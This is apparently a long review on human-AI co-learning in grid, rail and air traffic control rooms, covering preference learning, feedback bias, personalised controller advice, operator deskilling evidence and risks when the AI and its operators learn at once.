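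The main difficulty is that many rewards explain the same behaviour. A reward is feasible if the expert could not have done better under it. A reward of zero for everything is always feasible because it makes every choice equally good, but it gives an AI no goal.

Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024) proved in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* that also watching less skilled experts can narrow the range of rewards that would explain an expert's choices. Suppose that rewards run from 0 to 1 and that a senior operator always relieves a certain overload by splitting substation B rather than substation C. If that choice is optimal, B is worth at least as much as C, but the gap could be anything from 0 to 1. Now suppose that a colleague always splits C, with results known to be at most 0.1 worse. The gap can then be no more than 0.1, so C is a good fallback if a crew is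 working at B.

The colleague's behaviour helps only because it differs from the senior operator's and is nearly as good. A colleague who also splits B would add no information. The method also needs a reliable limit on how far each person's performance falls short of the best, and few control rooms are likely to have one.

### Learning from choices

*Preference learning* uses comparisons. The operator chooses between plans, and the AI adjusts its estimate of how much the operator cares about each goal. Take a simple score for a grid plan, with one weight for hours of overload and another for switching actions:

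$$S=-w_1\times\text{overload hours}-w_2\times\text{switching actions}$$

The AI starts with *w*<sub>1</sub> = 2 and *w*<sub>2</sub> = 1, so an hour of overload counts as much as two switching actions. Plan A has no overload but needs four switching actions, which gives a score of −4. Plan B has one hour of overload and one switching action, which gives −3. A logistic choice model turns the difference into a probability that the operator will choose A:

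$$P(A)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(S_A-S_B)}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{1}}\approx 0.27$$

The operator chooses A. The AI then changes each weight in the direction that makes this choice more likely:

$$w_i\leftarrow w_i+\eta\,\big(1-P(A)\big)\,\big(x_{B,i}-x_{A,i}\big)$$

Here *x* is the number of overload hours or switching actions in each plan, and η is the step size, set at 0.1. Because 1 − *P*(*A*) is 0.73, the weights become

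$$w_1=2+0.1\times0.73\times(1-0)\approx2.07$$

$$w_2=1+0.1\times0.73\times(1-4)\approx0.78$$

An hour of overload now counts as much as 2.7 switching actions. The scores are −3.12 for A and −2.85 for B, and the chance that the operator will choose A rises to about 43%. The AI still ranks B first. If the operator chooses A again in the same situation, the chance rises to 57% and the AI ranks A first.

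Two choices are little evidence for reversing a recommendation. The operator may have chosen A because a storm was approaching the line that B would overload. The score has no term for storms, so the AI attributes the choice to the two goals in the score and will penalize switching less on calm days too. A smaller step size would make the AI less sensitive to choices like this, but slower to learn.

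The two terms resemble those in real grid planning. *Towards Efficient Multi-Objective Optimisation for Real-World Power Grid Topology Control* (2025) describes a planner that looks for the plan with the lowest peak N-1 loading for each number of layout changes in the day. An operator who picks one of these plans shows how much extra loading they will accept to make one fewer change, but the developers set the trade-off for training in advance.

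In *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (2025), Lautenbacher, Rajaei and colleagues, with support from AI4REALNET, trained a set of policies that each weight three goals differently: keeping spare capacity on the lines, staying close to the default grid layout, and switching rarely. The operator would choose the policy with the most suitable balance.

On a test grid with five substations, they compared these policies with one trained only on line margins. The figures show the average share of a simulated week that each policy lasted before the grid failed.

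| Random line failures | Three goals | Line margins alone |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 83% |
| Up to two a day | 98% | 59% |
| Up to four a day | 90% | 66% |

The researchers picked the longest-lasting policy from each set, which probably explains part of the advantage. The grid was also tiny, and they used only two test scenarios. For co-learning, the main limitation is that the AI does not learn from the operator's choice of policy. An update like the one above could use that choice to set new weights.

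### How feedback misleads

All these methods treat an operator's choice as evidence of what the operator values, but people also choose for other reasons, such as the order of the list. If the operator's true weights are 2 and 1, but being listed first adds one point to a plan's score, an operator who always sees plan A first will choose it half the time instead of 27% of the time. An AI that ignores the order will adjust its weights until it also predicts 50%, which happens at about 2.1 and 0.7. Its weight on switching will then be 30% too low.

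Shuffling the list removes most of this bias. The operator would then choose A 31% of the time, on average. But shuffling makes a familiar table slower to read, so developers may prefer to keep the order fixed and estimate its effect.

The AI's own advice can similarly contaminate the data. According to CORDIS's *Modern ATM via Human/Automation Learning Optimisation*, a summary of MAHALO, an advisory becomes a reference point for the controller's own decision. MAHALO's AI always proposed turning one aircraft, while some controllers preferred to turn both slightly. Suppose controllers working alone turn both aircraft in 40% of conflicts, but settle for a single turn in half of those cases when the AI proposes one. The log will then show two turns in only 20% of conflicts, and a model trained on it will underestimate how often controllers prefer to turn both. To get cleaner data, a control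 room could hide the advice in some cases until the operator has recorded a first answer.

When operators reject a plan, its result stays unknown, which makes it harder for both the operators and the AI to learn. If operators distrust one substation and reject every plan that uses it, the AI never gets evidence that those plans work. A simulator can estimate the missing result, but it may leave out what made the operator reject the plan, such as a worn switch.

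Emergencies are too rare for the AI to learn much from them. Suppose a control room logs 5,000 choices a year, five of them in emergencies. A model that predicts every routine choice correctly and every emergency choice wrongly is still 99.9% accurate. It may also apply routine priorities in an emergency, when an operator who normally avoids switching operations may use them freely to prevent a blackout. Simulator exercises can supply more examples, but operators may take risks in them that they would not take on a live grid.

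One safeguard is for experts to check the feedback before the AI learns from it. *LLM-Enhanced Deep Reinforcement Learning with Human-in-the-Loop Calibration for Real-Time Optimal Power Flow* (2026) proposes this for an AI that sets power flows. A language model translates written operating requirements into training feedback, which experts can review and correct. According to the paper, corrupted feedback changes the goal of training, so the AI systematically learns the wrong behaviour. The training and review take place before the AI enters service, which also avoids the regulatory questions that in-service learning raises.

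### Designing airspace sectors together

A supervisor may recognise a bad airspace sector easily but struggle to state what makes a good one. *Automatic Airspace Sectorisation* (2013), a survey of programs that draw sector boundaries, describes one that scored much better than an existing tool. But some of its sectors were in pieces or had highly irregular shapes, because its developers had not yet included rules to keep each sector connected and compact. Controllers would have been very uncomfortable working with those sectors.

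AI4REALNET has developed an interactive method for this task, according to CORDIS. It uses CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy), an algorithm that improves a design over many rounds. In each round, the algorithm generates a batch of designs at random around a central one. It ranks them and moves the centre to a weighted average of the best:

$$m_{\text{new}}=\sum_{i=1}^{\mu}w_i\,x_{(i)}$$

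Here *x*<sub>(*i*)</sub> is the design in *i*th place, *w<sub>i</sub>* is its weight, and μ is the number of designs used. In an interactive version, a person's judgement replaces some or all of the calculated ranking. For example, if four designs place a boundary 10, 20, 30 and 40 km from an airport, and the supervisor ranks the 30 km design first and the 40 km design second, then with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 the next batch centres on 33 km. The algorithm also learns which changes work well together. If the preferred designs tend to move two boundaries in the same direction, later batches will do so more often.

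The supervisor only has to judge designs, not draw a good sector or explain what is wrong with a bad one, but the method requires many judgements. Twenty rounds of eight designs, at a minute per design, would take 160 minutes, and supervisors often have less time than that to split or merge a sector. The method therefore seems better suited to preparing sector plans in advance, or to cases where the program can first discard designs that would overload a controller. CORDIS lists the method among the project's advances in co-learning but reports no results from supervisors.

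### Advice in the controller's own style

The most direct evidence on whether an AI should learn an individual's habits comes from air traffic control. Researchers there use the term *strategic conformance* for how closely an AI's apparent way of solving a problem matches the person's own.

An early project, MUFASA, tested how controllers respond to advice that exactly matches their own solutions, without building an AI. Sixteen controllers resolved conflicts in a simulator and later received advice that seemed to come from automation. Some of it was a disguised replay of their own earlier solutions. They accepted the replays more often than other advice, agreed with them more and responded to them faster. TU Delft's *MUFASA 2* reports that they still rejected 61 of 256 replays, or 24%. The controllers may have been inconsistent or disliked advice from any source, including a colleague. In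 either case, a model that copied each controller perfectly would still have had almost a quarter of its advice rejected.

MAHALO then tried to produce matching advice with machine learning. *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, by Westin, Borst and colleagues, describes MAHALO's experiment with 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden. The researchers excluded two for faulty data, which left 18 in Italy with an average of 21 years of experience and 14 in Sweden with an average of 17.

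Each controller first resolved 36 conflicts by hand, consisting of six situations repeated six times. Four to six weeks later, the same controllers supervised an automated agent that handled routine traffic and gave advice on conflicts. They worked through two of the earlier situations nine times each. The advice came from one of three models:

- a personal model, matched to that controller's solutions
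- a group model, trained on the solutions of all the controllers
- an optimised model, which ignored their solutions and tried to keep aircraft apart with little deviation from their routes

The researchers also varied how much explanation the display included, from a line showing the advised heading to a diagram of safe and unsafe headings with a written reason.

Thirty-six solutions were too few to train a reliable neural network for each controller, so the researchers built the personal models themselves from patterns in each controller's solutions. The experiment therefore tested personalised advice, but not whether an AI could learn to personalise it.

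| | Which advice controllers agreed with more |
|---|---|
| **Italy, conflict A** | Optimised, compared with personal or group |
| **Italy, conflict B** | No overall difference |
| **Sweden, conflict A** | Personal or optimised, compared with group |
| **Sweden, conflict B** | Personal or group, compared with optimised |

Controllers followed optimised advice more closely than personal advice in one case out of four, and personal advice more closely in another. In Italy's conflict A, they changed the advised distance between the aircraft by an average of 0.5 nautical miles when the advice was optimised and 1.6 when it was personal. They also rated the optimised advice as more like their own solutions. In Sweden's conflict A, the average changes were 2.0 nautical miles for optimised advice and 0.7 for personal advice, though this difference was not statistically significant. Swedish controllers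 also responded faster to personal advice than to group advice in that conflict.

One reason is that most controllers had no consistent style to match. A few solved the same conflict the same way every time, but most varied which aircraft they turned, in which direction and by how much. The optimised advice also differed between the countries. In Italy it came early and aimed for a distance of about 7 nautical miles, while in Sweden it came later and aimed for more than 10.

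The distance between aircraft mattered a good deal. In Italy's conflict B, with the fullest explanation on screen, controllers whose usual distance was close to the one in the optimised advice typically left it unchanged, while the others typically changed the distance by 2.6 nautical miles. This may also be why explanations did not make advice more popular overall. *Transparent and Personalised AI Support in Air Traffic Control* uses the term "peculiar AI" for a system that does something strange for reasons the controller understands. Clearly explaining a distance that the controller considers wrong makes it easier for the controller to object, which is useful if the controller is right.

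Westin and colleagues conclude that personalisation makes advice more acceptable and easier to work with, but their results support only the weaker claim that it sometimes does. More acceptable advice also does not necessarily lead to better decisions, because an AI that copied its operator exactly could not correct any of the operator's mistakes. Matching the operator is safest where several solutions are equally good and differ mainly in style, and is a poor basis for deciding whether two aircraft are in conflict.

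### Whose judgement to learn

An AI that learns from one operator can fit that person closely, but it has little data and picks up the operator's bad habits. Westin and colleagues describe earlier work in which researchers trained a separate neural network for each of twelve novices. These personal models predicted the novices' solutions better than models trained on the whole group, and they worked best for novices who were consistent. Control rooms also have shift changes, and an AI that proposes different remedies depending on who is on duty may confuse the colleagues who take over its plans.

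Learning from a whole shift of controllers provides more data, but the average of their choices may suit none of them. If half the controllers turn an aircraft 15 degrees left and the other half turn it 15 degrees right, the average is straight ahead, into the conflict. MAHALO's group model avoided this by choosing among separate ranges of headings. The same problem can arise with safety margins, since the controllers tended to fall into two clusters, one of which preferred larger distances. Westin and colleagues suggest that controllers can be grouped by strategy, which would allow one model for each cluster.

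Learning only from the best operators would keep the AI from copying mediocre habits, but they are hard to identify. A dispatcher with few delays may be skilled or may work quiet shifts. Poiani and colleagues' result is also a reason to keep other operators' decisions, because a good operator who chooses differently from the best shows which alternatives are nearly as good.

These options can be combined. Developers can set the hard limits, such as N-1 security or the minimum distance between aircraft, as fixed rules that feedback cannot change. Within those limits, the AI can learn what makes a workable plan from many operators, giving more weight to those with a strong record on comparable cases. Westin and colleagues propose leaving a few settings to the individual controller, and consider the preferred distance between aircraft the most promising. A controller could then set this distance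 directly, so the AI would not have to infer it from 36 inconsistent examples.

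## How operators learn from the AI and how skills fade

Co-learning also requires operators to learn. They start with years of experience, so working with an AI can add to their skill or erode it, depending largely on how much of the reasoning they still do themselves.

### Four mental models

The four mental models that Mussi and colleagues describe cover different kinds of knowledge, and a gap in each leads to different mistakes.

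| Mental model | What the operator understands | A mistake if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **The network** | How it responds to events and actions | A grid operator splits a substation and overloads a distant line |
| **The AI** | What it can and cannot do | A dispatcher accepts a plan that sends a train through track repairs the AI has no data on |
| **Colleagues** | How one person's decisions affect the others | A supervisor merges two sectors and overloads the controller next door |
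| **Oneself** | One's own habits and biases | A grid operator avoids a substation because of a fault there years ago |

Operators build their model of the network over years of watching it respond. Their model of the AI is newer and can go out of date when developers change the AI. Their model of themselves is hard to build because people rarely see their own decisions side by side, and AI can also distort it. *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) cites research in which people who received recommendations with explanations became wrongly confident that they could do similar tasks in future. An operator with this false confidence may see no reason to practise.

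### The learning cycle

Mussi and colleagues want AI to support four stages of learning. Suppose a grid operator splits a substation, and a line 50 km away unexpectedly picks up load.

1. *Experience.* The operator sees the result, and the AI explains what contributed to it, such as high wind output and a line out for maintenance.
2. *Reflection.* The AI prompts the operator to suggest how these factors are related. The operator suspects that the split causes trouble only on windy evenings.
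3. *Forming a rule.* The AI supplies evidence for or against this idea. Past data might show the extra load on 14 of 16 windy evenings, but also on 9 of 24 calm ones, so wind matters but is not the whole story.
4. *Trying it out.* The operator tests a revised rule where a mistake can do no harm, and sees the outcome immediately. This provides a new experience, and the cycle starts again.

Explanations cover only part of this cycle, and Leyli-abadi and colleagues list three further kinds of support. One is *exploration*, which lets operators investigate something for themselves. A train dispatcher could simulate holding a freight train for three minutes, then for six, to find out when the delay starts to spread to passenger trains.

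In *animation*, the AI prompts the operator to think or contribute. For example, before it displays a plan for splitting the airspace, it might ask the supervisor to predict which sector will fill up first. The supervisor can then compare this prediction with the plan.

*Mirroring* shows operators patterns in their own behaviour. After several months, a grid operator might learn that they chose redispatch for 18 of 20 overloads, although switching would have worked in 11 of them. The operator may have had good reasons, so the pattern is only a reason to look into those choices. Operators may also resent mirroring if their managers can see the results.

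All three take time and attention, so they suit quiet hours or a review after the event better than a live emergency. They are also still proposals. Mussi and colleagues acknowledge that there is little evidence on how greater transparency affects operators' response times, workload or situation awareness.

### Why good advice can prevent learning

People often learn at work without setting out to. A dispatcher who asks a colleague how to clear a blocked junction may remember the answer next time. Researchers call this *incidental learning* because it is a by-product of the work, but it still takes mental effort. According to *Verification Learning Theory* (2026), what people retain depends on how they process information during practice, and intending to learn adds little.

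An operator who reads "split substation B" can relieve an overloaded line without working out why B is better than C, and so gets no practice at making that comparison. Better advice can make this worse, because the operator sees fewer bad results that force them to think.

Gajos and Mamykina (2022), in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, tested this effect in three experiments with 740 people. Participants decided which of two meals contained more of a nutrient, such as fat. Each question depended on one fact, for example that avocados are high in fat. Each fact came up three times, first in a test, then in a question with some form of help, and finally in a test without help.

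The researchers measured learning as the share of the possible improvement that participants achieved between the two tests, so going from 50% to 60% correct counts as 0.2. For comparison, participants answered some questions without AI and then found out whether they were right, with or without an explanation.

| AI support | Benefit while helped | Learning with AI | Learning from the result alone | Learning from the result and an explanation |
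|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Recommendation and explanation** | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| **Own decision first, then both** | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.35 |
| **Explanation only** | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.32 |

All three forms of AI support improved decisions at the time, but only the explanation without a recommendation helped people learn more than just finding out whether they were right. The result held when the researchers repeated that experiment with new participants. Someone given only an explanation, such as that avocados are high in fat, still has to find the avocado and draw the conclusion.

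The researchers had expected people to learn when they decided first. They suggest that participants may have accepted or rejected the AI's answer without combining it with what they knew. *Verification Learning Theory* notes that this finding is limited because the explanation came with a recommendation, before people knew whether they were right. Deciding first might teach more in a control room where operators later review how their decisions turned out.

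The experiments also differ from control-room work in that the AI was always right, little was at stake, and the participants had no special expertise. The final test came within the same short session, so it could not show whether the learning lasted. The explanation-only screen also drew more attention to the explanation, which may account for some of its advantage. Operators might think harder about advice than these participants did, but they also have to learn harder material than simple facts about food.

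### Training AI for accuracy or for learning

If different kinds of help suit different purposes, an AI could learn which kind to give. Buçinca and colleagues tried this on a task where people chose the better of two exercise programmes for a fictional person. The system could give no help, an explanation, a recommendation with an explanation, or a button that revealed both.

The researchers first collected data from 142 people who received a varied mix of these. They then used reinforcement learning to find the best kind of help for each situation, with the reward

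$$R=(1-w)\,p+w\,d$$

Here *p* is 1 if the person correctly answers the current question, and *d* is 1 if they later correctly answer a question on the same concept without help. Setting *w* to 0 trains the policy for accuracy, and setting it to 1 trains it for learning. The researchers trained separate policies for people with high and low *need for cognition*, a measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking.

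In the first test, with 316 people, the two goals partly conflicted. People with a high need for cognition made better decisions under the accuracy policy than under the learning policy, and learned about as much under both. People with a low need for cognition learned more under the learning policy, and their decisions were not significantly worse.

The second test, with 964 people, found less conflict between accuracy and learning. The accuracy policy again led to better decisions than the learning policy, this time for both groups, but the policies did not differ significantly in how much people learned. A policy that gave both goals equal weight did about as well on each goal as the policy trained for that goal alone.

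The goals may have seemed compatible only because no policy taught people much. The second test had 15 practice questions instead of 21. The explanations also gave facts about exercise without showing how to weigh considerations against each other, which was much of the task. Operators face the same difficulty when they weigh line loading against switching.

The accuracy results are probably optimistic too. The system had information about which of its recommendations were wrong and often withheld them, whereas a real AI has only an estimate of its uncertainty. With this filtering, people with a low need for cognition reached 77% accuracy in the second test, compared with 73% for the AI alone.

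In the second test, people with a low need for cognition learned more from explanations alone than from explanations with recommendations, but they also followed the AI more often when it was wrong. The explanations were true even when they supported the wrong choice, so people could learn a fact and still be misled. Gajos and Mamykina had found that people with a high need for cognition learned more from explanations alone than people with a low need did, so it remains unclear who benefits most.

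Better explanations may reduce the conflict between accuracy and learning. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) had the AI predict what a person would probably choose and explain how its own choice differed. For a grid operator likely to choose the closer substation C, the AI might explain why substation B relieves the line better. In an experiment with 628 people, such explanations improved unaided decisions more than ordinary explanations did, without making assisted decisions less accurate.

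Studies from 2026 that used different tasks from the nutrition experiment also suggest that help can harm later unaided work when it replaces a person's own reasoning. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), people who had used AI on fraction problems solved fewer and skipped more after it was removed. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes a logic-puzzle experiment in which people used AI more when requests cost less. Those who asked for help did worse after the AI was removed, though weaker solvers may also have been more likely to ask.

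The kind of request also matters. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) draws on a distinction between asking for just enough help to continue and asking someone else to do the next step. A dispatcher who asks which trains a delay will affect still has to choose a remedy, whereas one who asks for a new timetable does not. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), people relied on AI for fewer answers when feedback encouraged them to think about how they were using it. They then performed about as well unaided as people who had never had the AI.

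### Skill loss among doctors

These experiments mostly show people failing to learn a skill, but operators are already skilled, so the concern is whether their skills will fade. The best-known field evidence that AI can erode an existing skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel for growths that could become cancerous and AI can mark suspicious areas on the live video.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish centres. The study compared 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors did without AI, some in the three months before their centres introduced it and the rest in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a type of growth, fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The difference was six percentage points (95% confidence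 interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for other factors, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower.

The study was observational, so the AI may not be the cause. Patients, seasons or working conditions could have changed between the two periods. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) collects published objections, including that the two groups of patients differed in ways that affect detection. The study did not report how long doctors spent examining the bowel. The number of adenomas per examination and the detection of advanced growths also did not fall significantly, though both might be expected to fall if doctors had lost skill.

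*Brainrot* (2026), a paper on the risks of AI dependence, presents the study as showing a substantial loss of ability and notes that colonoscopies were randomly assigned to AI or no AI. Random assignment makes it less likely that doctors saved the AI for certain patients. But the comparison that matters here is between the earlier and later periods, and random assignment cannot rule out other changes between them.

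A Norwegian trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) measured how often 13 doctors found a growth of at least 5 mm across 5,013 colonoscopies performed before, during and after a period of AI use.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Less experienced doctors** | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
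| **Experienced doctors** | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group did significantly better or worse after using the AI than before. Individual detection rates fell for six doctors, rose for five and stayed about the same for two.

This does not refute the Polish result. The Polish doctors did their unaided examinations during a period when they were also using AI, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear once doctors stop using the AI. The experienced Norwegian doctors also gained nothing measurable from the AI, so they may never have come to depend on it. The less experienced doctors were still gaining experience during the trial, which could have hidden some loss, and three of them did only 14 to 25 examinations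 in the last phase, too few to reveal a modest change.

The Polish result is most relevant to AI that detects problems, because searching a video for growths is more like scanning a radar display for conflicts than choosing a switching plan. AI that lists remedies leaves the operator more to work out, but may weaken the operator's ability to find remedies without it. The Polish doctors also still did many examinations without AI, while a control room might leave it on for every shift, so its operators could go months without handling an emergency alone.

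### Evidence closer to the control room

There is very little direct evidence from controllers, dispatchers and plant operators. No field study covered here measured their unaided performance before and after an AI adviser entered service, partly because few operators have worked with such a system for long. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026) notes that air traffic control is still a manual task, with tools that predict conflicts but do not suggest how to resolve them.

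Much of the published work consists of warnings. *Interpersonal trust, institutional trust and trust in technology in Air Traffic Control* (2026) cites concerns that controllers would lose skills if they only supervised an AI that controlled the sector. *D32.4* (2026), a report from Europe's Rail, the EU's rail research partnership, predicts that Swedish train drivers will lose skills as they move towards monitoring. That prediction comes from a desk analysis and concerns drivers rather than dispatchers. The same report describes a Dutch simulation in which traffic controllers' workload increased.

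Older research on automation gives stronger reasons for concern. *User Centered Design (VII)* (2021), a review of cockpit design, cites a 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues that covered 18 studies. It found that more automation improved performance and reduced workload, but also reduced situation awareness and manual skill.

Airline pilots are perhaps the closest comparison, because they supervise reliable automation for hours and must be able to take over. Casner (2014) describes heavy use of cockpit automation as a new kind of inactivity, since pilots can be busy at work without practising some of their skills. His team tested 16 pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 flight hours, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. Casner told Inside Science that they were fairly good at noticing failed instruments but less good at working out what was wrong.

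This finding suggests that control rooms should test operators on diagnosis as well as detection. It is weaker evidence that automation caused the problem, because the pilots were tested only once and we can't tell how well they diagnosed faults years earlier. Casner also said that pilots were not really taught how to plan this kind of troubleshooting, so some may never have had the skill.

### Countermeasures and their costs

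An operator can decide before seeing the AI's advice. *Verification Learning Theory* cites research in which this reduced over-reliance, although Gajos and Mamykina found that it did not produce learning. Deciding first may still preserve an existing skill, because the operator keeps practising the whole decision.

Operators need more time if they decide before seeing the AI's proposal. In the earlier example of an overload at 14:00, the deadline was 14:05 for redispatch and 14:20 for choosing a switching action. If the operator needs 12 minutes to understand the problem and find a remedy, then six to check the AI's proposal, they finish at 14:18. They can still choose a switching action, but it is too late for redispatch. Deciding first therefore suits planning for the next day better than most emergencies.

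Control rooms can also schedule periods without AI. The 2026 study of trust in air traffic control suggests rotating roles and continuing hands-on control. This gives operators practice on live traffic, but they make worse decisions while the AI is off. In the earlier accuracy example, the operator was right 80% of the time alone and 92% with the AI. Switching the AI off for one shift in ten would add about 12 errors per 1,000 decisions across all shifts.

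Managers could turn the AI off only during quiet shifts to limit the harm, but operators would then practise mainly on easy cases. As a compromise, the AI could run in the background and raise an alarm only if the operator's plan would break a safety limit. The operator would still do the reasoning, although knowing about the alarm might make them less careful.

Simulator drills can include rare emergencies without endangering anyone. To preserve their unaided skill, operators have to repeat at least some of these drills with the AI switched off. *Low Frequency, High Complexity* reports a study of emergency doctors who trained on a simulator to perform a specialised heart ultrasound. Their proficiency fell by more than 30% after six months without retraining or clinical practice. The right interval between drills may be different for control room operators, because they use related skills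 every day.

Sullivan, Elshenawy and colleagues (2019), in *Acquiring and Maintaining Technical Skills Using Simulation*, distinguish initial, maintenance, booster and refresher training by trainees' current competence and by how often and how intensively they train. If a control room waits until skills have visibly declined, operators will need to rebuild them, so frequent short sessions may be safer. But if 40 operators each spend one day per quarter in the simulator, the control room loses 160 working days a year. The training also needs instructors and realistic scenarios, and operators will not practise handling telephone calls or missing data if the simulator omits them.

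The display itself could serve as training. Borst, Visser and colleagues tested this with 16 engineering students in *Ecological Approach to Train Air Traffic Control Novices*. All learned standard ways to resolve conflicts between aircraft, and half also trained with an ecological display that showed which speeds and headings would lead to a conflict. Both groups then took a test with an ordinary radar display.

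The groups' overall performance did not differ significantly. Those who had trained with the ecological display seemed to reflect more before acting, which delayed their actions but occasionally helped them solve an unfamiliar conflict. The experiment had eight people in each group and about three hours of training, so it could easily have missed a useful effect. It does show how to test a training aid properly, by removing the aid and seeing what people can do without it.

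### Measuring skill without the AI

Team performance can stay the same while the operator's skill declines. This could happen, for example, if the AI is right 90% of the time, its errors are independent of the operator's, and the operator comes to follow it more readily over a year.

| | At the start | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| **Operator's unaided accuracy** | 80% | 70% |
| **Adopts the AI's answer when only the AI is right** | 80% | 95% |
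| **Adopts the AI's answer when only the operator is right** | 30% | 50% |
| **Accuracy of operator and AI together** | 92% | 92% |

The control room's records would show no change, but if the AI failed, operators would make 30 errors per 100 decisions instead of 20. They would also catch fewer of the AI's mistakes, since they would now adopt half of its wrong answers in cases they could have judged correctly alone. If the AI improved, the decline could be even harder to notice, because team accuracy would rise.

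Comparing operators' unaided performance before and after the AI arrives is better, but it can still mislead. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) proposes measuring a *skilling effect*:

$$\lambda_t=\mathbb{E}\big[Y_t^{\text{AI removed}}\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[Y_t^{\text{never had AI}}\big]$$

Here *Y<sub>t</sub>* is the quality of unaided decisions at time *t*. A negative skilling effect means that people make worse unaided decisions after using the AI than they would have if they had never had it. Suppose unaided accuracy rises from 80% to 81% during a year with the AI, while similar operators without it improve to 84% through experience. The skilling effect is minus three points, even though the first group improved by one point.

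A control room could estimate this effect by giving the AI to a randomly chosen group of operators first and to the rest six months later. Both groups would work through the same simulated cases with the AI off, once before the rollout and again just before the second group receives it. The cases should include rare faults, and the scores should cover diagnosis and speed as well as the final choice. The first test has to come before anyone uses the AI because that baseline can't be measured later.

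## What happens when both learn at once

Tests of operators' unaided skill are easiest to interpret if the AI stays the same throughout. In co-learning, the AI changes too, partly in response to its operators, so what each learns about the other may already be out of date.

### The coupled loop

An operator learns where the AI is reliable, then accepts some of its proposals and corrects others. The AI in turn learns from those choices, for example through preference learning. Let *m<sub>t</sub>* be the operator's mental model of the AI in period *t*, and θ<sub>*t*</sub> the AI's parameters. Each depends on the other's last state:

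$$m_{t+1}=F(m_t,\theta_t),\qquad \theta_{t+1}=G(\theta_t,m_t)$$

Suppose an AI forecasts that a power line will reach 94% of its limit on windy evenings, when the true figure is 100%. The operator notices the pattern and adds six points. Developers then retrain the AI on the operator's corrected figures, and it forecasts 100%. The operator still adds six points out of habit, gets 106%, and pays for unnecessary redispatch. If the next round of training uses that figure, the AI will forecast 106% and the operator will expect 112%.

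Both corrections were reasonable responses to what the other party had been doing. Training on the measured load instead of the operator's figure would stop the AI's forecast from climbing, but redispatch changes the load, so the measurement no longer shows what the load would have been without redispatch. The operator also needs to know that the AI has changed.

How fast each party learns also matters. *Becoming Team Members* distinguishes co-adaptation, which takes seconds to hours and may not last, from co-learning, which takes hours to weeks and persists, and co-evolution, which takes weeks to years. An operator can adjust within a shift. If the AI changes only once a month, the operator has most of that month to work with a stable system, but if it updates after every decision, it keeps changing while the operator is adjusting to it.

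### A good course and a bad one

When co-learning goes well, the operator and the AI correct each other's errors. For example, when a grid operator rejects plans that rely on a worn switch, the AI stops proposing them. The AI also points out switching plans that would have avoided redispatch, and the operator starts to look for such plans.

Joint learning can also start to go wrong without anyone noticing. Suppose the AI's data omits a new solar park. The AI advises leaving a nearby line alone, and the operator objects at first. The park produces little power during several cloudy weeks, so the line doesn't overload and the operator stops objecting. Developers treat the accepted advice as correct and train the next version on it. On the first clear day, the line overloads without a warning from either the AI or the operator.

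The earlier accuracy example shows how differently these courses can end. The AI starts out right in 90% of cases and the operator in 80%, and their errors are independent. In the good course, each party learns to avoid half of the errors that only it made. In the bad course, each party starts making half of the errors that only the other made.

| Per 100 cases | At the start | Good course | Bad course |
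|---|---|---|---|
| **Both right** | 72 | 85 | 72 |
| **Only the operator wrong** | 18 | 9 | 9 |
| **Only the AI wrong** | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| **Both wrong** | 2 | 2 | 15 |
| **They disagree** | 26 | 13 | 13 |

Disagreement halves in both courses, so a manager who tracks only how often operators accept the AI's advice would see the same improvement. But in the bad course, 15 errors per 100 cases now pass without either party objecting. To tell the courses apart, the control room needs cases with answers independent of both the operator and the AI, such as measured outcomes or a detailed simulation.

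Ahmed, Anni and Rony (2026), in *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration*, use "false convergence" for teams that accept a flawed conclusion too early because the AI's output is fluent and confident, and "epistemic drift" for workers' gradual loss of confidence in their own expertise. Their paper synthesises earlier research and does not test how common either problem is. Both terms describe effects on people, but if the AI were retrained on the conclusions a team had accepted, it would learn from the flawed ones too.

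### Why a better model can make a worse team

An update that makes the AI more accurate can still lead its user into errors. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor whose AI predicts with 95% accuracy which patients will return to hospital. After a year, she has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98% accurate but makes its errors on elderly patients. The doctor does not know this and follows the AI in the cases where it is now wrong.

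Bansal and colleagues measure this risk with a *compatibility score*. Of the cases the old model got right, it is the share that the new model also gets right:

$$C=\frac{\text{cases both models get right}}{\text{cases the old model got right}}$$

Suppose an old model is right in 80 of 100 cases and a new one is right in 85. If the new model is right in 68 of the 80 cases the old one got right, the score is 68/80, or 0.85. The update fixes 17 of the old model's 20 errors but adds 12 new ones, all in cases where operators had learned to trust the AI.

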